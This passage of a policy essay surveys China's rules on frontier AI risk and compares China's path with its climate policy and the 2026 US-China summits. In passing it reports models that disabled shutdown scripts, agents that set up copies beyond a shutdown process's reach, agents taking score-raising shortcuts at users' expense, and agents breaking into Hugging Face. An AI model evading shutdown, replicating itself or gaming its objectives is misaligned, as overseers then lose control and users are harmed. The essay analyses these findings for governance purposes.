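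An ethics committee may have to review an AI project. Under trial measures in force since December 2023, outside experts must also review some highly autonomous decision systems and models that could mobilize public opinion. These experts can ask whether people could control the system, but the measures don't set a test for control. In August 2026 an industry vice minister, Xin Guobin, said that several cities were being organized to carry out AI ethics reviews, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

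The main check comes before launch. A service that could influence public opinion, which includes almost any public chatbot, needs a security assessment and a filing with the CAC. The assessment follows the CAC's content standard, which puts political violations first. Testers give the model at least 500 questions it should refuse, and it must refuse 95% of them. They also check that it doesn't refuse too many harmless questions.

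The introduction to the 2024 version of this standard asked companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to the risk of AI being misused for biological or chemical weapons. The required tests do not measure these abilities, so a model that can copy itself could pass if it answered the questions properly. The CAC could still object, because it reviews filings in private and has wide discretion, but no published rule requires it to.

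After launch, the company must put visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content and hidden labels in the files' metadata, under rules in force since September 2025. If the chatbot imitates a human companion, a further regulation from April 2026 applies.

The Interim Measures do not require separate approval for publishing a model's weights. Publishing them also makes the labeling rules much harder to enforce, because anyone who runs the model on their own computer can remove the labels.

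The exemption for internal use matters more for catastrophic risk. A company that never launches a model but uses it to design the next one can skip the CAC's assessment. The self-acceleration that TC260 warned about in September 2026 would happen during this internal use, and it could advance far before the company had to file anything.

### The May 2026 guidelines on agents

The warnings have had a clearer effect on the rules for agents. The CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry jointly issued guidelines for agents on 8 May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

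The Straits Times reported that developers should become better at detecting improper behavior by an agent, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it. For example, if a company asks an agent to clear out old files and it starts deleting customer records, monitoring software should detect that this goes beyond the task and cut off the agent's access. The company should then restore the records from a backup. Recovery isn't possible for secrets that an agent has already sent to someone else.

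The agencies also divide decisions into three tiers, according to *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a digest of the document and of Caixin's analysis. Only the user may make some decisions, the agent may make others with the user's authorization, and it may make the rest by itself. For example, a travel-booking agent might compare fares on its own but need permission to buy a ticket. Users keep the right to know what an agent is doing and have the final say.

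That principle is useful for ordinary products but harder to apply when an agent takes thousands of small steps. Nobody can approve each one, so the user approves the goal and may never see a dangerous step. The user's final say also depends on the agent obeying it, and four months later TC260 described models that had disabled the script meant to shut them down.

In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official named "behavioral loss-of-control" as a risk of agents, along with privacy leaks and unauthorized actions. Those other risks suggest that the official meant malfunctions more than a threat to human survival. The same official called the guidelines a concrete measure to carry out AI Plus, and the agencies list 19 areas where they want people to use agents, from scientific research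 to health care.

The guidelines are a policy document that tells officials what to work on and companies what to expect, but a company would not break the law by ignoring them. Wang Xinrui of the law firm Shihui Partners said they were aimed at governments, state-owned enterprises and large platforms that need rules for trying out agents. The guidelines could become stricter in some sectors, because the agencies support mandatory standards for agents in health care, transport, the media and public security.

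Beijing can act much more forcefully when it wants to. Just over two weeks before the guidelines came out, the office that reviews foreign investment blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal. That order protected Chinese technology from a foreign buyer. The authorities have announced no similar order to stop a Chinese model on the grounds that it was too dangerous.

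### The Cybersecurity Law, emergency plans and standards

An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added a clause on AI. The clause commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to strengthening risk assessment and safety supervision. It has the highest legal rank of any text in this section, but it gives companies no specific duty. A regulator could cite it as a basis for stricter rules later.

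In February 2025 the government also revised its national emergency response plan and included AI safety among the risks that officials should monitor. The plan gives officials a reason to prepare for an AI accident but does not require developers to prevent one.

| Text | Legal force | What it means for severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Binding on public services | Security assessment before launch, mainly of content |
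| Labeling measures, 2025 | Binding | Labels on AI-generated content |
| National emergency plan, revised 2025 | Directs officials | AI safety is a risk to monitor |
| Cybersecurity Law, amended version in force 2026 | National law, but the AI clause addresses the state | A general promise of risk assessment and supervision |
| Agent guidelines, 2026 | Policy document | Detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior |
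| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024–2026 | Voluntary guidance | The fullest account of loss of control |

According to Geopolitechs, TC260's first safety framework was mainly valuable as a basis for more detailed rules. Chinese regulation often develops this way. For example, the content standard for chatbots began as a technical document from the same committee and later became a national standard that companies follow when they file.

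Some Chinese standards are mandatory, most are recommended, and a third kind only gives guidance. According to a list of new rules by Han Kun Law Offices, the market regulator published eight AI documents of this third kind in May 2026, including one on how agents connect to each other. TC260 published guidelines on the ethics and safety of AI applications the same month.

The large totals that officials give for AI standards reveal little about catastrophic risk, because a standard can make factory software more reliable without reducing the risk from a frontier model. Xin put the number of key AI standards at nearly 200, and the market regulator said in November that China had led the development of 78 international ones, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Forty-nine of the 78 cover particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing.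 The regulator also mentioned an international guideline on the risks of generative AI, with deepfakes and "poisoned" models as examples.

### The long wait for an AI law

A general AI law could make some of this advice legally binding. The State Council included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but the 2025 plan included only work on legislation for AI's "healthy development". By then the government was regulating one problem at a time. Wang Xinrui called this "small-incision" legislation and thought it suited a field where products change quickly.

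Officials became more eager for AI legislation in 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on it, and the State Council called for faster progress in its plan for the year. In August Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into a broader law. Scholars at Zhejiang University had written a proposed text by October.

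The most specific promise came on 3 November, when Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC said China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation (基础性综合性立法), Caixin reported. Wang also promised further laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, as well as safety standards and ethical norms for AI's whole life cycle. Caixin noted that China still had no national law specifically on AI.

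Covering the whole life cycle could be a real change because it would include training and internal use, which the Interim Measures mostly do not regulate. But Wang applied the phrase to standards and ethical norms, which may be voluntary. He did not give a date or say whether developers would have to test for loss of control, or what would happen if a model failed. The Five-Year Plan had already called for security assessments and risk management over the whole life of AI systems, so Wang mainly added a promise to move quickly.

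The same news conference also showed the government's priorities. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reported it as an announcement that AI Plus would expand. The agency promising the law is also responsible for getting more people to use AI. It may write good safety rules, since a serious accident would damage its program, but it has little reason to write rules that delay the best Chinese models.

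### Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has set thresholds for dangerous AI, which the regulators have not done. It published them in a framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. In the framework, a red line is an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model could contribute to one. The 2024 paper *Towards AI-45° Law* had proposed the yellow line as a trigger for stricter testing, so that developers of weaker models would need only basic checks. Its title refers to a 45-degree line on a graph, along which safety and ability should rise together.

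The researchers place each model in one of three zones for each risk. In the green zone, a developer can release the model normally and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer needs stronger safeguards and tighter control over who uses the model. In the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is lower. The researchers choose a zone based on where the model will run, who or what might cause harm, and what the model can do. For example, the ability to hack is more worrying in an agent with internet access than in a program on an isolated computer.

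*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) tested 18 models, eight of them Chinese, for seven kinds of risk. Version 1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated the assessments of five of those risks.

| Risk | Result in July 2025 | Update in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line | Limited success in harder scenarios |
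| Biological and chemical weapons | Most models may be in the yellow zone | None |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone | Newer reasoning models were more persuasive |
| Deception | Mostly green; some reasoning models yellow | A little bad training data made models dishonest in unrelated areas |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line | Agents learned unsafe shortcuts from their own experience |
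| Self-replication | Mostly green; some reasoning models yellow | Most models made copies; few escaped a shutdown |
| Collusion between agents | Not given a zone | None |

No model was in the red zone for any risk. The weapons result was the least certain because the tests measured knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. The researchers wanted a more detailed study of how a real attacker might use the models.

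In the newer self-replication test, the researchers ran each model as an agent on a cluster of computers and told it to keep its service available. An automatic process then kept shutting down copies of the service. The agent could see the number falling and had the tools to start more copies, but the only lasting solution was to set up a separate service that the shutdown process would not reach.

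Fourteen of the 21 model versions tested never managed this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 70% of attempts and DeepSeek-V3 in 50%. Many others kept adding copies to the service that was being shut down. Some started far more copies than they needed, which in a real system would take computing power from other users.

The experiment's setup makes this result less alarming. The researchers had told the agents to keep the service running, so the results do not show that the models have a survival drive. The agents also had permission to start programs on the cluster, while a model escaping from a company would have to get past the company's security. But the experiment does show that an ordinary instruction can lead a model to work around a shutdown. The self-replication results also cover only models from 2025 or earlier, although the update included GPT-5.2, Kimi K2 and other newer models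 in some tests.

The findings on agents are directly relevant to the May guidelines. Liu and colleagues let agents build up memories and tools, and found that many adopted shortcuts that earned a better score at the user's expense. Reminding the agents to be safe gave only "superficial protection". A developer who only instructs an agent to respect the user's final say should therefore expect the instruction to fail sometimes.

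One result was more encouraging. Some agents spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rewrote their own instructions. The researchers gave one agent's new instructions to four models and tried 30 attacks on each. The number of successful attacks on the weakest model fell from 16 to 10. Much of the discussion on Moltbook was about safety and attacks, which may have made the agents more cautious than most discussions would have.

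The tests go out of date quickly. Liu and colleagues stopped adding models at the end of January 2026 and concluded that the threat of advanced autonomous cyberattacks was still low. Less than six months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The researchers had warned that they might not have drawn out each model's full ability and that fixed tests cannot keep up with rapidly improving models.

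Other Chinese institutes are also building tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the Beijing institute that Zeng Yi heads, is a set of tests for frontier risks. But neither institute can order a company to suspend a model, and Shanghai's rule for the red zone has never been applied because no model has reached that zone.

### What companies have promised and published

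Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, made the strongest early promise of any Chinese developer. In May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, along with OpenAI, Google and others. The signatories promised to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that point. They also agreed to publish their plans by February 2025.

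In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed a domestic pledge organized by China's AI industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams and have testers attack their models to find weaknesses (red teaming). The pledge is voluntary and gives regulators no way to punish a company that breaks it.

Such promises are hard to check from outside, as DeepSeek's case shows. In 2025 the *South China Morning Post*, citing an unnamed source, reported that the company had tested whether its models could replicate themselves or carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek did not publish the results. If the report is right, the company takes frontier risk more seriously than its public documents suggest, but outsiders cannot tell how difficult the tests were or whether a bad result would have stopped a release.

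The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, compared Chinese and American developers in December 2025. Its reviewers gave these overall grades:

| Company | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | D | 1.17 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.98 |

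The three leading American companies were well ahead, but Zhipu scored slightly higher than Meta, so the gap is not simply between the two countries. No company did better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The reviewers relied heavily on what companies publish, which lowers the grade of a company that tests its models in private.

Zhipu has since written a plan for open-weight models with Concordia AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) came out in November 2026, 21 months after the Seoul deadline. It adopts red and yellow lines from the second version of Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and applies them more strictly, because a developer cannot withdraw published weights.

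Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open model by what a skilled attacker could make it do, rather than by its behavior at release. An attacker can train away an open model's refusals, and some methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model fail after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples. Leaving the dangerous material out of the original training data works better, though an attacker can still supply it later. An open model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

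In the yellow zone, the developer should release a model in stages or only to approved users. If the model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend or postpone its release. Zhipu had already released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, citing the risk of misuse. It first let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing safety evaluations. No regulation required these steps, so this is the clearest case of a Chinese developer changing how it releases a model because of frontier risk.

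The framework's red lines include loss of control, yet Tse and colleagues left that danger out of their analysis of how open release changes the risks. They said there was no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes loss of control worse, and promised to add the subject if new evidence appeared. They may be right about the evidence, but a model that escaped control would be harder to stop if its weights were already public.

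Safety can also be an argument for openness. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to analyze the attack because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. If a rule had kept all capable models closed, Hugging Face would not have had that tool.

People from four other large companies, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, have at least contributed to proposals for restraint in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which Zeng Yi led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. The document recommends testing for dangerous abilities before deployment, and postponing deployment if necessary. It also calls for caution in developing superintelligence until people can show that it is safe and controllable. It goes further than the official warnings, but it does not represent the position of any company or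 government.

### Quiet preparation or voluntary safety?

China may be preparing quietly through its administration. The CAC already requires every public chatbot to pass an assessment, and it supervises the drafters of the safety framework. It could add a test for self-replication to that assessment much faster than a government that had to create a regulator first. Officials are also right to be careful about making a test compulsory before it works. The Carnegie Endowment described AI safety measurement as immature everywhere, and thought good evaluations would be critical if China wanted to improve frontier safety without heavy-handed rules.

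The other reading is that Beijing enforces its rules on political content but lets companies manage frontier risk voluntarily. A company can lose the right to offer its chatbot if it skips the content assessment, but no rule requires it to run the tests in TC260's framework. China Media Project urged caution about the belief, which it traced to people such as Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging.

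The second reading describes the present rules better. China has had this checkpoint since 2023 and has warned of self-replicating AI since 2024, but it has not publicly connected the two. The first reading is still plausible as a forecast, especially for agents, where officials have moved from general warnings to specific instructions in less than two years.

Regulators could also be privately pressing companies about frontier tests, which would fit with DeepSeek's unpublished work. But secrecy makes it harder to find out when the system fails. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) argues that the debate in China is quiet because of "control, not consent". Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned the public, which would be much harder for a Chinese researcher to do.

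The United States does not have stricter national rules on frontier AI than China. Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to test for loss of control or letting the government reject a dangerous model. The government's AI standards center has started work on voluntary standards for agents. The Straits Times notes that China has not proposed the independent monitors that Anthropic wants inside AI companies, and that China's standards allow outside safety assessments but do not require them. American federal law does not require them either.

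California is stricter in one respect, because a law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including loss of control, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The law does not require models to be approved before release or to pass a set test. China requires a filing before a public launch but no public plan for catastrophic risk. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

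Thorbecke pointed to China's "burdensome regulations" to argue that American lawmakers can no longer use China as an excuse for doing nothing. She is right that Chinese companies face more rules before a public launch. But most of that burden comes from content rules, and Washington could not learn from them how to regulate a model that hides its abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind earned their better grades mainly through voluntary policies that they could change, as Zhipu could change its new framework.

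## Whether Beijing could come to accept limits: the climate precedent and the 2026 summits

For years, China's leaders resisted limits on carbon emissions, which they thought would slow growth, but they later made cutting emissions a national goal. Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that AI safety could follow a similar path if Chinese officials come to see it as a domestic priority instead of a foreign demand.

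### How China adopted the climate goal

China was a founding member of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, so it officially took climate change seriously from the start. But it was short of electricity. During the manufacturing boom of the 1980s and 1990s, peak demand often exceeded supply by 10 to 20%, and rolling blackouts were common in parts of the country. Chinese negotiators opposed binding commitments and argued that industrialized countries, which had caused most past emissions, should bear more of the cost.

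In 2007 President Hu Jintao said that for most developing countries, growth and better living standards were the "foremost priority" (第一要务). The standards committee TC260 applied the same Chinese phrase to innovation in its 2026 AI safety framework. Some commentators went further and alleged a "low-carbon conspiracy" (低碳阴谋), in which the West used climate change to slow China down. Chan considers this view far from mainstream, though some who called climate change a hoax were influential.

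Chan places the turning point in the late 2000s and gives several causes, including Chinese research. Twelve government agencies spent four years studying how climate change would affect China, and in 2006 they published a National Assessment Report on Climate Change. They found that climate change was already threatening the country's ecosystems and food supply, partly through worsening droughts. Because Chinese officials had reached these conclusions about their own country, the findings were hard to dismiss as foreign pressure.

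Another cause was self-interest. China is the world's largest importer of oil and gas, and clean energy could make it less dependent on them. In 2011 the government made clean technology a core part of its 12th Five-Year Plan. Talk of a low-carbon conspiracy stopped after that, although Chan says it is unclear whether censors helped end it.

This happened slowly. Hu gave his speech a year after the assessment came out, so the research did not change China's negotiating position at once. The first promises were mild. In 2009 China promised to cut its emissions per unit of GDP by 40 to 45% between 2005 and 2020, which left total emissions free to grow. If GDP doubles while emissions per unit fall by 40%, the total still rises by 20%. Xi did not promise carbon neutrality until 2020, with a deadline of 2060, and he did not promise a specific cut below the peak until 2025, 18 years after Hu's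 speech.

### Belief or industrial interest

Chan thinks Chinese officials sincerely believe in the danger of climate change. His main evidence is that China is moving away from coal, which it has plenty of. A government that cared only about reducing fuel imports would have little reason to do this. Chan also mentions the effort to reduce emissions from steel, aluminum and cement. Both are good evidence that energy security isn't the only motive, but they don't prove a concern for the climate. Replacing coal also reduces smog in Chinese cities and creates customers for Chinese solar and battery companies.

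Ding and Seligsohn (2026) give a less flattering account in *An Accidental Climate Revolution*. They describe China as "walking a mundane path to global transformation" rather than taking on climate leadership. If the revolution was accidental, it did not require a change of belief. Li (2026), in *Made in China*, likewise emphasizes products over promises, arguing that China is reshaping the world's climate future "not on paper, but on the ground". At the UN climate conference in the Brazilian city of Belém in November 2025, the only electric vehicles on the streets came from two Chinese companies, BYD and Great Wall Motors.

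If research and belief changed China's climate policy, an official study of loss of control might be enough to start a similar change on AI. If industrial interest was the main cause, warnings will achieve little until restraint benefits industry. The timing suggests that research opened the debate but industrial interest decided the outcome, since the conspiracy theory persisted after the 2006 assessment but not after the 2011 plan.

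### Where the comparison breaks down

Solar power can replace coal and supply the same electricity, whereas a company that delays a frontier model usually gets nothing comparable in return. Clean technology was expensive at first, though, and governments created much of the early market with subsidies and targets. Beijing could create a market for safety testing by making tests compulsory, but that market would be tiny compared with those for cars and electricity, and few companies or local governments would lobby for it.

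China has a substitute in one respect. Most of AI Plus involves specific jobs that do not require superintelligence, such as adjusting the settings in an asphalt factory. Beijing could therefore limit the most powerful models and still keep much of the economic benefit it wants. An American company whose value depends on being at the frontier would lose more from such limits. China's advantage will shrink if its factories come to depend on agents that need frontier models to work well.

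The harm is also different. China had already suffered droughts and crop failures when its officials accepted climate targets. The worst harm from AI has not occurred anywhere, and incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face did far less damage than a bad harvest. A late cut in emissions still reduces future warming, but a policy adopted after an AI system had permanently escaped human control would be useless. China took 23 years to get from joining the IPCC to the 12th Five-Year Plan, and TC260 already describes AI progress as self-accelerating.

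Climate targets are also easier to check. Officials can estimate emissions from the amount of fuel a country burns, but no one has agreed on a unit for measuring how dangerous an AI model is. The computing power used in training is a rough substitute, and it will become less accurate as developers find ways to build more capable models with less of it.

Finally, China became the world's largest emitter, so its own cuts could noticeably reduce the threat to its farms. In AI, American companies are ahead, so a Chinese official could reasonably think that limits on Chinese models alone would do little to protect China, and could repeat Hu's argument that the countries in the lead should go first.

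### Which safety measures could serve growth

Chan writes that Chinese officials can take large-scale AI risks more seriously without believing that superintelligence is near. This is clearly true of some measures because they make AI products better. A company will pay more for an agent that does not delete its records. Hospitals and power companies need protection from AI-assisted hackers whatever they think of superintelligence. Shared reports of failures would help every developer avoid repeating them. Stronger safeguards could also help Chinese models sell abroad.

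Tests of whether a model can replicate itself or help with weapons are a harder case. Running them is fairly cheap, but they reduce risk only if a bad result can delay a release. If a model stays competitive for six months, a one-month test uses up a sixth of that time and a six-month delay uses up all of it. A national rule would keep Chinese companies from losing customers to less careful rivals at home, but not to rivals abroad.

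Other measures would slow growth with no obvious commercial return, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model, a ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models, and limits on using AI to build better AI. Each would take away something Beijing wants, whether more capable models, influence in the Global South or faster research. Officials would accept such measures only if they believed the danger justified the loss, or if they got something in exchange, such as equal limits on American companies. The 2026 summits were the obvious place to ask for such a concession.

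### What the two governments agreed in September

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials who favored such talks told Chow (2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*) that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read this would have good reason to share as little as possible.

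The two sides discussed AI again in September, during trade consultations just before Xi's state visit to Washington, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that at the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards and Trump opposed curbs. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

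Both governments then published short statements announcing a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", or SI, for all AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement kept "AI".

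The agreement left practical questions open. Elias Mercer noted in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If a Chinese AI agent escaped from a test and broke into an American company's servers, Beijing might learn of it first, but a prompt warning would reveal both the model's abilities and the developer's mistake. Without an agreed threshold, officials could decide the incident was too small to report. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the two governments should get used to talking before a crisis forces them to.

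American policy soon became less clear. On 29 September a Chinese spokesperson said that Beijing was willing to continue the exchanges, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Within days Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and instead announced a voluntary accord with the heads of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

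### What the Chinese account of November leaves out

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that he did not promise a slowdown. On 16 November, the day Qing Yuan's essay appeared in *Qiushi*, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent.

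Trump and Xi met three days later in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to Xinhua's official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xi said the two countries should improve communication and coordination, guard against AI risks and ensure that AI is "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下), a phrase he had also used in July. AI comes last in a list that includes Taiwan, trade, drugs and telecom fraud.

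The American account comes from what Trump and Bessent said the next day. Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to develop joint guardrails for AI, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent saying that they had also agreed humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account mentions neither agreement.

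| Meeting | Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| September | Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| September | Next round | "By" November 2026 | "In" November 2026 |
| September | Incidents | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |
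| November | Human control | Humans must be involved in military decisions | AI in general must stay under human control; nothing on military use |
| November | Guardrails | The two presidents will develop them jointly | Not mentioned |
| November | Cooperation | Competition continues alongside the safeguards | Trump proposes cooperation on farm goods, energy and "superintelligence" |
| November | Chips | Nvidia's H200 remains the best chip China may buy | Not mentioned |
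| Both | Slowing AI down | No commitment | No commitment |

Official accounts of summits are selective, so an omission does not prove that Trump and Bessent made up the agreements. Xi may have agreed in general terms but not wanted to commit in writing before officials had worked out the details. But when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting. The omission in 2026 is therefore a reason to treat the military agreement as unconfirmed.

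Its scope is also unclear, because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", which is much narrower. A drone that chose its own target would violate the first version but might be allowed under the second.

Trump's guardrails are even less defined, because he did not explain what they would restrain. On the day he met Xi, he told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An agreement between two countries would not strictly contradict this. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Little in these statements would have changed the mind of a Chinese official who already suspected that safety talks were a form of containment.

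By early December there was no public sign of a separate session of the Dialogue, although both governments had expected one in November. Officials may have counted their talks in Shenzhen as that session, but they have not published an account of what they discussed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

China's position on AI resembles its position on climate in 1988 more than in 2011. Beijing has accepted that the risk is real and joined a discussion of it, which requires little of it, but it has not accepted a limit on any model. Washington has not asked it to accept one that would also bind American companies.

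### Signs that the limit is moving

Chinese officials can now warn of human extinction in a Party journal, so stronger warnings alone would be little evidence that policy was changing. Decisions that required Beijing to give something up would be better evidence.

| Change to watch for | Why it would matter | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The CAC tests for self-replication or help with weapons before a launch | A dangerous model could fail, however politically reliable it was | Another voluntary framework |
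| An AI law covers training and internal use | Regulators could act before a company released anything | A promise of "life cycle" standards |
| A regulator delays a Chinese model because it is dangerous | Beijing would have given up some growth for safety | A company that chooses to release a model in stages |
| Several agencies study what loss of control would do to China | It would repeat the climate assessment of 2006 | A warning from one scholar |
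| A government plan sets a binding target for AI safety | Local officials would have to meet it, as they do for carbon emissions | More mentions of AI safety |
| A Chinese summit account describes joint guardrails or alert thresholds | Beijing would have committed itself in writing | An American official's description |

The first of these is probably the easiest, because the CAC could start with a lenient threshold that delayed few models. Regulators could tighten it later, much as China moved from limiting emissions per unit of GDP to limiting total emissions. A public order to delay a leading Chinese model would be the clearest sign that Beijing accepts limits, but it is the least likely for now because it would mean overruling the agencies responsible for AI Plus.

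The tone of state media could also signal a change in Beijing's position. The low-carbon conspiracy theory disappeared once clean technology had become a national priority. If Chinese commentators stopped treating a slowdown as an American trap and began to discuss what China might gain from one, they would probably be following a change in the leadership's thinking. If diplomats used WAICO to discuss loss of control, that would be a more surprising sign than another essay in *Qiushi*.

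Signs that Beijing is moving away from limits could include officials dropping "human control" from their standard phrases, exempting agents from the safeguards they proposed in May, or letting the dialogue with Washington lapse after a new round of chip controls. TC260 has released a version of its safety framework every September since 2024, which provides a regular check on Beijing's position. If the 2027 version finally includes guidelines on catastrophic risk, it will matter whether they specify when a developer should stop.
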